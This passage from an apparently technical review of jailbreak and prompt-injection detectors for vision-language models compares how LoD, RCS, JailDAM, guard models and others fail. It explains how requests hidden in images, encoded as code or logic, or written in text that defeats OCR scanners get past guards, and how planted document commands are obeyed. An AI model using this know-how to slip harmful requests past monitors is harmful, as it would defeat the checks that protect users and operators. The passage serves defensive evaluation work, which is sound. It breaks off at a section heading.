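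As an invented example, suppose that safe inputs typically score about 0.05 in each of four layers, and an attack scores 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05. A detector that used only the last layer would classify the attack as safe. An autoencoder trained only on safe inputs might reconstruct the attack's scores as 0.10, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. The squared differences would add up to an error of about 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.66. Liang and colleagues found that attacked inputs generally scored between safe and unsafe ones, as though the attack had weakened the signal without removing it.

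Training without attacks should help LoD avoid learning the peculiarities of any one attack, but its training data could still skew what it learns. The safe inputs came from GQA, a set of questions about what is visible in a scene, and the unsafe ones came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers generated images for both, which reduces one difference, but the two sets still differ in style and subject. A probe could partly learn to distinguish questions about scenes from requests for instructions. The autoencoder's model of normal inputs is also limited to what GQA covers.

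### Measuring distance from known inputs

LoD's autoencoder is a kind of one-class detector, which developers fit only to harmless inputs and which flags anything far from them. JailDAM applies this idea more directly. According to the RCS paper, it uses CLIP embeddings, so it needs nothing from the target model, and an autoencoder that learns what harmless inputs look like. It classifies an input as a jailbreak if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly.

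A detector fitted only to harmless inputs does not need examples of future attacks. But because it measures how unfamiliar an input is, it cannot tell an attack from a harmless input of an unfamiliar type, such as a medical scan if its training pictures were all everyday scenes.

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) adds a second reference set, of malicious inputs, and measures which set a new input is closer to. It uses the target model's hidden states rather than CLIP's embeddings, on the assumption that safety training leaves useful information in those states.

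RCS first chooses a layer by comparing how well different layers separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The prompts are paired and have almost the same wording, so a layer that separates them must be responding to something other than topic or style. LoD's training data isn't matched in this way. The middle layers separated the prompts best on three measures, including the width of the gap between the groups. In the LLaVA model the RCS researchers tested, the best were layers 14 to 16.

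The hidden state at the last position of the prompt can contain 4,096 numbers, many of which have nothing to do with safety. A small neural network reduces it to 256. The researchers trained this network on about 2,000 samples to keep inputs from the same data set together and to push the centres of the harmless and malicious groups apart. RCS then scales the result to length 1. In the nearest-neighbour version, the score is

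s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎ʰᵃʳᵐˡᵉˢˢ‖ − ‖z − z₍ₖ₎ᵐᵃˡⁱᶜⁱᵒᵘˢ‖

Here z is the reduced vector for the input x, and the other two vectors are its k-th nearest neighbours in the harmless and malicious sets. A higher score means the input is relatively closer to the malicious examples. The researchers use k = 50 so that a few odd or mislabelled examples have little influence.

The next table gives an invented example with k = 3. RCS flags any input that scores above zero. For comparison, the table includes a one-class detector that flags any input more than 0.60 from its third-nearest harmless neighbour.

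| Input | Distance to third harmless neighbour | Distance to third malicious neighbour | RCS score | One-class detector | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photograph | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 | Passes | Passes |
| Attack of a known type | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 | Flags | Flags |
| Harmless medical scan | 1.10 | 1.25 | −0.15 | Flags | Passes |
| Attack of an unfamiliar type | 1.10 | 1.20 | −0.10 | Flags | Passes |

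RCS corrects the false alarm on the medical scan because the scan is even further from the malicious examples than from the harmless ones, but it misses the unfamiliar attack for the same reason. The one-class detector catches that attack only because it flags everything unfamiliar. RCS recognises a new attack only if its hidden states in the model are close to those of older attacks.

The link to a likelihood ratio explains why two distances can be better than one. The likelihood ratio compares how common inputs like this one are among attacks with how common they are among harmless inputs:

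Λ(z) = p(z | malicious) / p(z | harmless)

If a detector had the exact densities of attacks and clean inputs, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio of attack density to clean density would catch as many attacks as possible at any given false positive rate. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A one-class detector has only the clean density, so it ranks inputs correctly only if the attack density is the same everywhere.

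Distances to neighbours give a rough estimate of both halves. In a crowded region, the k-th neighbour is close. The standard estimate of density from n samples is

p(z) ≈ k / (n · V · rᵈ)

where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, d the number of dimensions and V a constant that depends on d. With equally large harmless and malicious sets, k, n and V cancel out, which leaves

Λ(z) ≈ (r_harmless / r_malicious)ᵈ

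In two dimensions, the ratio for the known attack in the table would be (0.90 / 0.40)² ≈ 5.1, so an input like this would be about five times as common among attacks as among harmless inputs. The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the harmless neighbour is further away than the malicious one, which is also when the RCS score is positive.

The match is less exact at other thresholds, because RCS subtracts the distances while the ratio divides them. Distances of 0.2 and 0.1 give a smaller RCS score than distances of 1.0 and 0.8, but a larger ratio. The researchers choose the threshold on a held-out part of the training data, so it may not be zero. More importantly, the lemma applies only to the kinds of input that the reference sets represent, so it gives no guarantee for an attack that resembles neither set.

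RCS also has a version that describes each reference data set by its centre and spread. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts the same distance as larger in directions where the data set varies little. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless data set minus the distance to the nearest malicious one. This version stores less than the nearest-neighbour version but assumes that each data set forms a roughly oval cloud.

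Both versions add little delay. In the researchers' tests, the target model took 0.64 seconds to process a prompt. The nearest-neighbour version added 0.026 seconds, or about 4%, and the Mahalanobis version added 0.036 seconds, or about 5.5%. The check finishes before the model writes its first word, so the model uses no compute generating answers to inputs that RCS blocks.

### Guard models

A guard model classifies content by its meaning. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning an existing language model on examples that people or other models have labelled as safe or unsafe. The guard reads a user's input, the target model's answer or both, and returns a verdict. It doesn't need access to the target's weights, so it can protect a closed model as easily as an open one.

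The original Llama Guard handled text. According to Xie and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned Llama-2 on about 10,000 prompts and responses to write "safe" or "unsafe". An operator can use the probability the guard assigns to "unsafe" as a suspicion score and set a stricter or looser threshold. Llama Guard 3 Vision extends the approach to images and text together. GuardReasoner-VL, which also handles both, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

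Omni-modal guards accept text, images, sound and video in one model. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three recent designs. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that handles all four kinds of input, and both come in 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes. OmniGuard adds reasoning, while GuardReasoner-Omni's training also included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. MultiGuard trains a small classifier on the internal representations of a multimodal model, so it resembles LoD's probes more than a guard that writes its verdict in words.

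Wang and colleagues asked the guards for a verdict in two parts. The first is "safe" or "unsafe", and the second is a risk category or "N/A". For a picture accompanied by a question about robbing a bank, the expected verdict is "unsafe" with the category "Illegal Activity". They use ten categories:

- illegal activity
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud
- hate speech
- sexual content
- privacy violations
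- cybersecurity threats
- unlicensed professional advice
- other sensitive topics

The category lets an operator handle flagged content differently by type. For example, an operator can block instructions for violence but send a medical question to a more careful model. None of the ten categories covers planted instructions, so a guard that uses them may let through a prompt injection whose content looks harmless.

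A guard learns from labelled examples, but data sets define unsafe content differently. Wang and colleagues collected nearly 184,000 samples from 37 sources. They converted the existing labels to the ten categories where those labels were clear and compatible. For the rest, several language models labelled each sample independently, and the researchers accepted a label only if enough of the models agreed, for example two out of four. People corrected samples with low agreement. A guard trained on such data partly learns the judgement of other AI models, including any errors they share.

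The researchers also trained three guards of their own from open models, using text, image and audio samples from the collection that were outside the test set. They left video out of the training to test whether the guards could judge a kind of input they had no safety training on.

This approach assumes that the guard can recover the harmful meaning from the input and that its training covered something similar. Disguising a request makes both less likely, since the guard has to undo the disguise before it can classify the request. A guard that reads only text cannot detect a request contained in the image.

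Guards need more memory and compute than probes or distance scores. The operator has to keep a second model in memory and run it on every input, and a guard that reasons generates many more words before its verdict. Checking the target's answer as well adds another run, but it can catch an attack whose input looked harmless.

### Access, cost and assumptions compared

| Family and detector | Access to the target model | Cost | What has to be true |
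|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: JailGuard | Inputs and answers | Eight to nine times the normal answering time | Small changes break attacks but not harmless inputs |
| Consistency: MirrorCheck | Inputs and descriptions | About 15 seconds per image, less with fewer drawing steps | The attack makes the model misdescribe the picture |
| Consistency: CIDER | None | About one second per input | Denoising moves an attack image away from the harmful text |
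| Internal signals: GradSafe | Weights and gradients | An extra backward pass | Safety training makes harmful requests produce similar gradients |
| Internal signals: HiddenDetect | Hidden states and word scores | Little beyond normal processing | Refusal words score highly in some layers even when the answer complies |
| Internal signals: LoD | Hidden states | Small probes and an autoencoder | Attacks leave an unusual pattern across layers |
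| Distance: JailDAM | None | CLIP embeddings and an autoencoder | Harmless inputs resemble those in the training data |
| Distance: RCS | Hidden states | About 4–5.5% of the time needed to process a prompt | New attacks lie closer to known attacks than to harmless inputs |
| Guard models | None for guards that read inputs and answers | A second model in memory and at least one run per input | The guard can recover the harmful meaning and its training covers it |

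*The timings come from different hardware and models, so only their rough size is comparable.*

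## Why detectors miss new attacks and flag harmless inputs

A detector can fail even when the attacker knows nothing about it. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers used to build the detector and the inputs it receives in use. A new attack may not leave the trace the detector is built to find, and a harmless input may differ so much from the developers' examples that the detector flags it as an attack. A detector with both problems can still score well in testing if the test's attacks and harmless inputs come from sources that are easy to tell apart.

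### Traces that only some attacks leave

Liang and colleagues, who developed LoD, ran five other detectors on the same attacks. They applied four attack methods to 400 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful questions with pictures. For the fifth attack, HADES, they used its published data. The harmless inputs were 400 questions about pictures from SEED-Bench, which tests image understanding. The table shows each detector's AUROC on each attack.

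| Detector | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| CIDER | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| JailGuard | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| GradSafe | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

*AUROC with LLaVA as the target model, from Liang and colleagues.*

None of the five detectors did well on every attack. JailGuard was the most consistent, but its best score was only 0.79. Each of the others scored below 0.5 on at least one attack.

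A score below 0.5 is worse than chance and means the detector tends to rank attacks as safer than harmless inputs. GradSafe scored 0.06 on UMK, so in about 94 of 100 random pairs of one attack and one harmless input, it rated the harmless input as more suspicious. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since GradSafe would flag most of the harmless inputs before it flagged the attacks. Reversing its rankings would raise its score on UMK to 0.94 but lower its perfect score on MML to zero.

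Each detector's assumptions may explain many of these failures. HADES shows the model harmful words and a picture of the harmful subject, which should trigger the refusal words that HiddenDetect looks for. MML encodes the request, and HiddenDetect checks at the end of the prompt, perhaps before the model has decoded it.

UMK pushes the model towards agreeing, which may interfere with the gradient that GradSafe calculates for the answer "Sure". This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe scored 0.97 on UMK with Qwen2.5-VL as the target and 0.88 with CogVLM. Perhaps the attack didn't work on those two models. The scores cover all attacked inputs, including any that would have failed.

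CIDER's score of 0.35 on VAJM is more surprising because CIDER is designed to detect computed images of this kind. One possible reason is that SEED-Bench's questions are about the picture, so denoising may also lower the similarity for harmless inputs.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most attacks at the low false-positive rate an operator would want. When Liang and colleagues set each detector to flag 1% of the harmless inputs, MirrorCheck caught only 8% of the VAJM attacks and HiddenDetect only 12% of the UMK attacks, although each had an AUROC of 0.93 on those attacks.

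Training a detector on labelled examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. The researchers also tested the version of GradSafe with a classifier trained on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. On Qwen2.5-VL, training raised the AUROC slightly on four attacks but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.36 on JOOD, whose mixed pictures are unlike anything in ToxicChat's text conversations. On CogVLM, training helped with most attacks, raising the AUROC on HADES from 0.54 to 0.98. The LLaVA figures are identical with and without training on all five attacks, which looks like a copying error.

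*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found an even larger gap between familiar and new prompts in guard models that read only text. The study tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Many of the new prompts placed the request in a business or research setting and avoided openly harmful words.

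By Young's counts, the published set also had a much larger share of harmless conversations, 500 of 1,300 prompts compared with 10 of 145 in the new set. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore seem to get worse on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell by 26 points, but the figures imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the published set and between 19% and 27% in the new one. Most of Qwen3Guard's drop does reflect worse detection. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the published set and between 29% and 36% in the new one.

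Whether unfamiliarity caused the drop is less clear. The new prompts, which Young wrote for the study, were also subtler than the published ones. One printed example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), a question that many people would want a guard to allow. Qwen3Guard may have seen the published prompts in training, but Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this.

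### Harmless inputs that look suspicious

JailDAM is a one-class detector, so it may flag harmless inputs just because they are unfamiliar. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, the paper behind RCS, tested this by training JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet, a set of questions about general pictures. The researchers first tested the detector on the remaining 20% and attacks from MM-SafetyBench. They then added harmless questions about medical images and harmless text-only instructions to the test, without retraining the detector.

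JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.91 on the first test to 0.71 on the second. It still caught 95% of the attacks, down from 98%, but its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.57, so more than four in ten of its alarms were false. Any imperfect detector would lose some precision on the second test, because that test contained more harmless inputs to flag by mistake.

The autoencoder's average reconstruction error was 0.099 for the familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical images. Any threshold low enough to flag the average attack would therefore also flag the average medical image.

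The figure of 0.71 applies only to the mixture in that test. When harmless inputs come from several sources, the overall AUROC is

AUROC = Σⱼ wⱼ · Aⱼ

where wⱼ is the share of harmless inputs from source j and Aⱼ is the AUROC when the attacks are compared with that source alone. As an invented example, suppose a detector scores 0.91 against everyday photographs and 0.45 against medical images. If a tenth of the harmless inputs are medical, its overall AUROC is 0.86. If nine-tenths are medical, as they might be in a hospital, it is 0.50. The detector and the attacks are the same in both cases.

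The RCS researchers then gave JailDAM a second autoencoder, trained on malicious inputs, and compared the two reconstruction errors. On their own, harder test, this raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92. Most of the improvement came from detecting 93% of attacks instead of 71%. The false positive rate, which the second autoencoder was meant to reduce, fell only from 27% to 24%.

JailGuard raises some false alarms because it rotates harmless photographs, which can change their meaning. A 6 turned upside down, for example, reads as a 9. Even when the correct answer stays the same, the altered picture may be harder for the model to read. In one example from the RCS paper, a user asks the model to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out bots. The model reads different characters in different copies, so JailGuard flags the question.

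That photograph comes from VizWiz, a set of pictures that blind people took and asked questions about. VizWiz supplied 450 of the 1,000 harmless inputs in the RCS test, and the rest were text. JailGuard flagged 52% of the 1,000 with Qwen2.5-VL as the target model, 35% with LLaVA and 22% with InternVL3.

The same test may understate how many attacks JailGuard can catch. JailGuard's AUROC with Qwen2.5-VL was 0.44, partly because the model refused most altered copies of some attacks. The refusals agreed, so JailGuard did not flag the input. This counted as a miss even though the model had given no harmful answer. The RCS researchers seem to have rerun JailGuard without its rule for flagging unanimous refusals, and they acknowledge that their configuration may not be the best one.

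Some harmless inputs cause false alarms because they closely resemble known harmful requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these pseudo-malicious prompts. One example asks how to make a bomb-shaped cake. In another, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. Adding more harmful examples to a detector's reference data could make such mistakes more likely, unless the data also include harmless requests on the same subjects.

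The paper rates LoD and JailDAM as not robust to pseudo-malicious prompts, but it also promotes a competing detector, so that rating needs independent confirmation. On the text model Llama 2, the new detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of pseudo-malicious ones. This suggests that detectors can separate jailbreaks from pseudo-malicious prompts, at least in text.

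### Tests that a detector can pass by recognising the source

JailDAM's original evaluation took all its harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2 and all its attacks from three other collections. The collections differ in picture style, layout and wording as well as in harmfulness, so a detector could score well by learning to recognize MM-Vet v2 without learning anything about attacks.

To find out how easy this was, the RCS researchers tried a simple distance test. They recorded the hidden states in LLaVA's layer 16 for 414 harmless examples from MM-Vet v2, then measured each new input's Mahalanobis distance from them. The test used no malicious examples, no autoencoder and none of the training that RCS uses. It reached an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 95.5% for JailDAM.

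LLaVA's hidden states could contain information from safety training, which might explain some of that success. But the same distance test reached 97.7% with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model for general image and text understanding. On the researchers' own test, which had more varied harmless inputs, two simple classifiers using FLAVA embeddings reached AUROCs of only about 60% and 62%. Because these classifiers differ from the distance test, the drop doesn't measure the shortcut exactly, but it does suggest that the original evaluation was easy for reasons unrelated to harm.

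Liang and colleagues repeated their comparison with the same five attacks but different harmless inputs. They replaced the SEED-Bench questions with 400 from MM-Vet v2, whose questions require several skills at once.

| Detector | Harmless inputs from SEED-Bench | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CIDER | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| JailGuard | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| GradSafe | 0.73 | 0.61 |
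| HiddenDetect | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| LoD | 0.9999 | 0.98 |

*Average AUROC over the same five attacks on LLaVA, from Liang and colleagues.*

JailGuard went from moderately useful to slightly worse than chance even though the attacks stayed the same. Changing the harmless data can also raise a detector's score. With Qwen2.5-VL as the target, HiddenDetect's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82 when MM-Vet v2 replaced SEED-Bench as the harmless data. A single AUROC therefore depends on both the detector and the harmless data used to test it.

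### How well the RCS and LoD results hold up

Newer detectors have done well on attacks they were not trained on, which is the best reply to these criticisms. RCS reached an AUROC of 98.6% on LLaVA in a test of this ability. The researchers trained it on two kinds of attack from the JailbreakV-28K collection and kept a third, FigStep, for the test. The training data also excluded the adversarial images of Qi and colleagues.

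FigStep supplied only 150 of the 900 malicious test inputs, but RCS's overall AUROC of 98.6% still rules out a large failure on it. Even if RCS ranked all the other attacks perfectly, its AUROC on FigStep would have to be about 92%. This is evidence that RCS can recognise some unfamiliar attacks.

The test also partly prevents a detector from succeeding just by recognising where an input came from. Its text inputs come from two collections, XSTest and FigTxt, and each supplies both harmless and malicious prompts. But all the harmless images come from VizWiz and all the malicious ones come from elsewhere, so a detector could still separate them by source. The 98.6% figure pools text with images, so it doesn't show how well RCS would separate attacks from harmless pictures of the same style. *SALLIE* (2026), a later study of hidden-state detection, at least counts errors separately for text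 and visual inputs.

At the researchers' chosen threshold, this version of RCS caught 97% of the attacks but flagged 15% of the harmless inputs. With Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged 24%. The LLaVA result varied considerably over 20 training runs, and the lowest false positive rate was 2.8%. A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms if the scores of new harmless inputs shift above the threshold but mostly stay below those of the attacks. The RCS paper suggests that operators could set the threshold for a false positive rate below 1%. They would need harmless examples that resemble their own traffic to do so, and the paper does not report how many attacks RCS would still catch.

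RCS correctly classified only 11.2% of attacks spread over several messages when its reference data contained no examples of them. In these attacks, each request seems harmless, but together the requests lead towards a harmful goal. Adding five to ten examples improved performance sharply, with little loss on the original test.

The paper explains the quick improvement with an estimate of how many examples the Mahalanobis version needs for each kind of attack:

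n ≥ C · (r + 1)/ε² · log(2K/δ)

Here r measures how many independent ways the examples vary inside the detector, ε is the acceptable error in the score, K is the number of attack types, δ is the accepted chance of failure and C is an unknown constant. If r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 44C. The observed five to fifteen examples would fit if C were between 0.1 and 0.3, but the researchers inferred that range from the result rather than measuring it. The formula supports the idea that a detector can learn a uniform type of attack from few examples, but it doesn't predict how many. Someone also has to notice a new attack and label examples of it before the detector can learn it, so the first people to use an unfamiliar method may get through.

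LoD's results look stronger still. Its AUROC was above 0.999 for every attack on all three target models, and it caught at least 99.8% of the inputs from each attack when set to flag 1% of the SEED-Bench inputs. Liang and colleagues trained it without any jailbreaks, so it could not have memorised these methods.

The choice of harmless test inputs makes the result less general than it appears. LoD learned what is normal from GQA's questions about scenes, and the harmless inputs from SEED-Bench are also questions about pictures. With MM-Vet v2 as the harmless set, LoD's average AUROC was still 0.97 to 0.98 on the three models, but its lowest score was 0.89, for MML on CogVLM. Neither SEED-Bench nor MM-Vet v2 was designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the shopkeeper's question.

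The threshold also transfers less well than the AUROC. The researchers set it at 0.075 for LLaVA, using about 200 harmless inputs from another benchmark, MOAT. All five attacks scored above that value, and the reported results imply about 10 false alarms among the 400 SEED-Bench inputs. But the average reconstruction error on harmless MM-Vet v2 inputs was 0.107, which is above the threshold. A few large errors may have raised that average, but because no error exceeded 0.75, at least about 5% of these inputs must have been above the threshold, and the true share is probably higher.

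LoD may be using another kind of shortcut on MML by reacting mainly to the attack's format. MML gives every request similar decoding instructions, and although its 400 requests differ in content, their reconstruction errors on LLaVA all fell between 0.44 and 0.54. The errors for VAJM ranged from 0.37 to 0.96. Researchers could check this explanation by encoding harmless requests in the same way and seeing whether LoD flags them too. Liang and colleagues do not report such a test.

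Neither RCS nor LoD was tested against inputs designed to evade it. Liang and colleagues say their evaluation does not cover some cases, including attacks that manipulate a model's internal representations.

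## What a detector reads and what never reaches it

The detectors in the previous section received each attack but scored it wrongly. A detector can also miss an attack because the surrounding software never sends it the part of the input that contains the attack, or sends it a different version of the image from the one the model reads. Retraining the detector or changing its threshold doesn't help in these cases, because the error comes from how developers connected the parts of the system.

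### The same request as text and as pixels

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (*0%, 45%, or 99%*, 2026) tested three guard models on 100 harmful requests in August 2026. They first typed each request without an image. They then wrote the same words as plain text on a picture and typed only "Answer the question shown in the image." They did not disguise the wording in either version.

Two of the guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B, accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also accepts images. The researchers repeated the test with 200 harmless requests, 100 of them ordinary and 100 chosen because they look suspicious.

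| Guard | Sent as | Harmful | Suspicious-looking but harmless | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

*Requests blocked out of 100, from Zhang and colleagues.*

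The text-only guards passed every request sent as an image, whether harmful or harmless. The researchers' software discards the image before it calls a text-only guard, so each guard received the same typed sentence 300 times. The result was therefore certain before anyone ran the test. It would be more useful to measure how much harm gets through because these guards never receive the image.

A guard's failure to catch harmful requests sent as images matters more when the model behind it rarely refuses them. Pixtral 12B, an open vision-language model, refuses few of these requests. WildGuard reduced the attack success rate on Pixtral from 45% to 0% when the requests were text, but only from 60% to 59% when they were images. GuardReasoner-VL reduced the image rate from 60% to 2%. InternVL3-8B refuses most of the requests, and image attacks on it succeeded only 8% of the time without a guard,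 so WildGuard's weakness on images made little difference.

A guard that receives the image may still make little use of it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token, in a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. At the verdict, image tokens received about 6% of the attention. They would have received 47% if attention had been spread equally across all tokens. The paper cautions that low attention does not prove the guard ignored the image.

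### Who produced the refusal

When a system with a guard refuses a request, either the guard blocked it or the guard let it through and the model refused. Published results usually give only the total refusals, and readers tend to credit them all to the guard.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two. When a guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed sentence and never queries the model, so an exact text match finds every block. A language model then identifies refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share is

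share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

They calculated this for WildGuard placed in front of Pixtral and InternVL3. Two of the three settings used encoded attacks, which rewrite a harmful request as a programming exercise or a formal logic problem.

| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence, with the request in the image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
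| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded one | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

*Counts out of 100 requests, from Zhang and colleagues. In the first row, the model refusals are for Pixtral and InternVL3 respectively.*

Every row uses the same guard, the same two models and the same set of harmful requests. The attacks differ slightly because the requests in the images were not encoded, but WildGuard would have received the same fixed sentence either way. An attacker can produce the first two settings against a real system, but the third can occur only in a test, because a real system's operator does not have the plain request.

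For InternVL3 in the first row, the paper reports 91 refusals with WildGuard in place but 75 for the same requests with no guard. These numbers should be close, because WildGuard blocked nothing and so forwarded every input unchanged. The guard's share is still 0%, since the count of zero blocks does not depend on how anyone classified the model's answers.

A guard's share of refusals also does not measure how much harm it prevents. When the requests were typed plainly, WildGuard's share was 100% on both models because it blocked all 100 requests. That cut successful attacks by 45 percentage points on Pixtral but by only five on InternVL3, which would have refused nearly all of the requests anyway. A share of 0% does not mean that a system is unsafe, either. When the requests were in images, WildGuard contributed nothing on InternVL3, but the model's own refusals held the attack success rate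 to 7%.

The distinction matters most to an operator who is replacing the model. If the old model produced nearly all the refusals, a new one that refuses less could make the system much less safe, even with the same guard and settings.

### Showing the defence what the attacker hid

The third setting arises because researchers testing an encoded attack have two versions of each request, the plain one from the benchmark and the encoded one that the attacker sends. If their software gives the defence the plain version, the test doesn't show whether the defence can handle the encoding. This made WildGuard's modest benefit look very large. The guard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read the encoded requests and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain ones.

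The largest single discrepancy came from ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a defence that works in up to four steps:

1. The model answers the input as usual.
2. If the input includes an image, the model judges whether its own answer is harmful.
3. If it judges the answer harmful, the model describes the image.
4. The model answers again, using the description in place of the image.

The prompts for the last three steps each repeat the user's request, so whoever runs the test has to decide which version to insert. Zhang and colleagues sent encoded requests as text, with and without an unrelated picture, which was included only to trigger ECSO's extra steps.

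On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the programming disguise, adding the picture lowered attack success from 68% to 5% when ECSO received the plain request, an apparent benefit of 63 points. When ECSO received only what the attacker had sent, the benefit was 3 points and not statistically significant.

The researchers had collected those two results on different days, and hosted models can change, so they reran four combinations of model and attack, collecting results for both versions together. The benefit with the attacker's version on Flash-Lite was now 11 points, still not significant. Across the four combinations, showing ECSO the plain request exaggerated its benefit by 23 to 49 points, so changes in the models do not explain the effect. The effect did not appear on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the formal-logic disguise, where ECSO reduced attack success by 24 points with the plain request and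 27 points without it.

Even the 63-point result had a serious drawback. With the unrelated picture attached, Flash-Lite refused 78% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 11% without it. ECSO did not change either rate.

Zhang and colleagues expected the plain request to help mainly in the second step, where the model judges its own answer. To check, they supplied it to one step at a time on Pixtral and InternVL3. Supplying it to the second or third step made no significant difference, but supplying it only to the last step lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two cases where the overall effect was large. This was because the model was more likely to refuse a plainly worded harmful request than the encoded version, not because the defence had become better at recognising the attack.

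SemanticSmooth avoids the problem because it does not need to interpret the hidden request. It rewords the input several times and chooses among the resulting answers. It cut the programming disguise's success rate on InternVL3 from 57% to 2–3%, whichever version its internal judge received. It was much less effective against the formal-logic disguise, and that result was also the same under both test methods.

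This mistake is easy to make. ECSO's reference code has a single field for the request, so it cannot distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark records. Zhang and colleagues also found that MM-SafetyBench, the source of the requests in the LoD comparison, stores the two versions side by side without labeling them. CIDER's code keeps them separate and documents the difference. They examined four other sets of test code in all and found no published result that this error had inflated. Their own ECSO measurements are the only confirmed case, so it is unclear how often the error affects published results.

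### Text that the model reads and the scanner misses

An operator can use a text-only guard on images by adding optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of words into text the guard can check. This can work only if the OCR software reads everything in the picture that the model can read. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their result to such systems.

OCR can usually read large, clear lettering in an image. *DIVA* (2026), a study of image jailbreaks, reports that OCR found the harmful keyword in every image the study sampled. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) found that current VLMs also read text laid over images well. The difficulty is deciding what the text means. The keywords in *DIVA* included "beat", "steal" and "gun", which appear in many harmless pictures, so a filter that blocked them would raise many false alarms. To avoid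 these, the filter would also have to consider the picture and the user's question.

The scanner and the model are more likely to read text differently when it is less regular. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), which trained a VLM to read tiny and blurred text, conventional OCR relies on document-like clarity. It does poorly on blurred or low-resolution scenes because it cannot use the surrounding image and language to work out unclear words. A VLM can sometimes infer those words from context.

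*ArmorOCR* (2026) catalogues text that is hard for machines to recognise, including rotated, mirrored, very small, low-contrast and handwritten text, and lettering blended into the scene. Such text helps an attacker only if the target model can still read it. According to IT-Online, DeepKeep says that in its InkJect tests, skewing the text or distorting its perspective defeated OCR scanners but not the models. It gives no figures for this.

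*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) gives independent evidence that two readers fail on different pages. It counted complete failures, such as output in the wrong writing system, on a set of documents that included some deliberately altered ones. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a model built for reading documents, failed on 260 Korean documents (14.3%), while Qwen3-VL-4B, a general VLM, failed on 119 (6.5%). If both received the same documents, PaddleOCR-VL failed completely on at least 141 that Qwen did not. A scanner built on PaddleOCR-VL would have had no usable transcript of those pages. On Chinese documents, the small Gemma4-E2B failed 29.6% of the time, so developers who test a scanner only in English could miss a high failure rate in other languages.

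An instruction that a detector misses can still fail, because the model may read it and carry on with the user's task. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted the same commands in documents supplied either as text or as page images. When told to add a marker to its answer, GPT-5-nano obeyed 78% of the time in text and never in page images. Qwen3-VL-8B was given a different command, to replace its answer with a set phrase, and obeyed 99% of the time in text and 78% in page images.

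The researchers also found that models often transcribed a command correctly and identified it as a command without following it, so illegible text did not cause all the failures. Legibility still affected Qwen, which followed the replacement command over 25 points more often when the font size rose from 20 to 32. An attacker who shrinks text to get it past a scanner may also make it less effective on the model.

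They also found that Qwen obeyed commands far more often when given an OCR transcript of a page than when given the page itself. An operator who adds a transcript for the guard to check should therefore be wary of giving it to the model too, since this could make any command the guard misses more dangerous.

### Resizing after the scan

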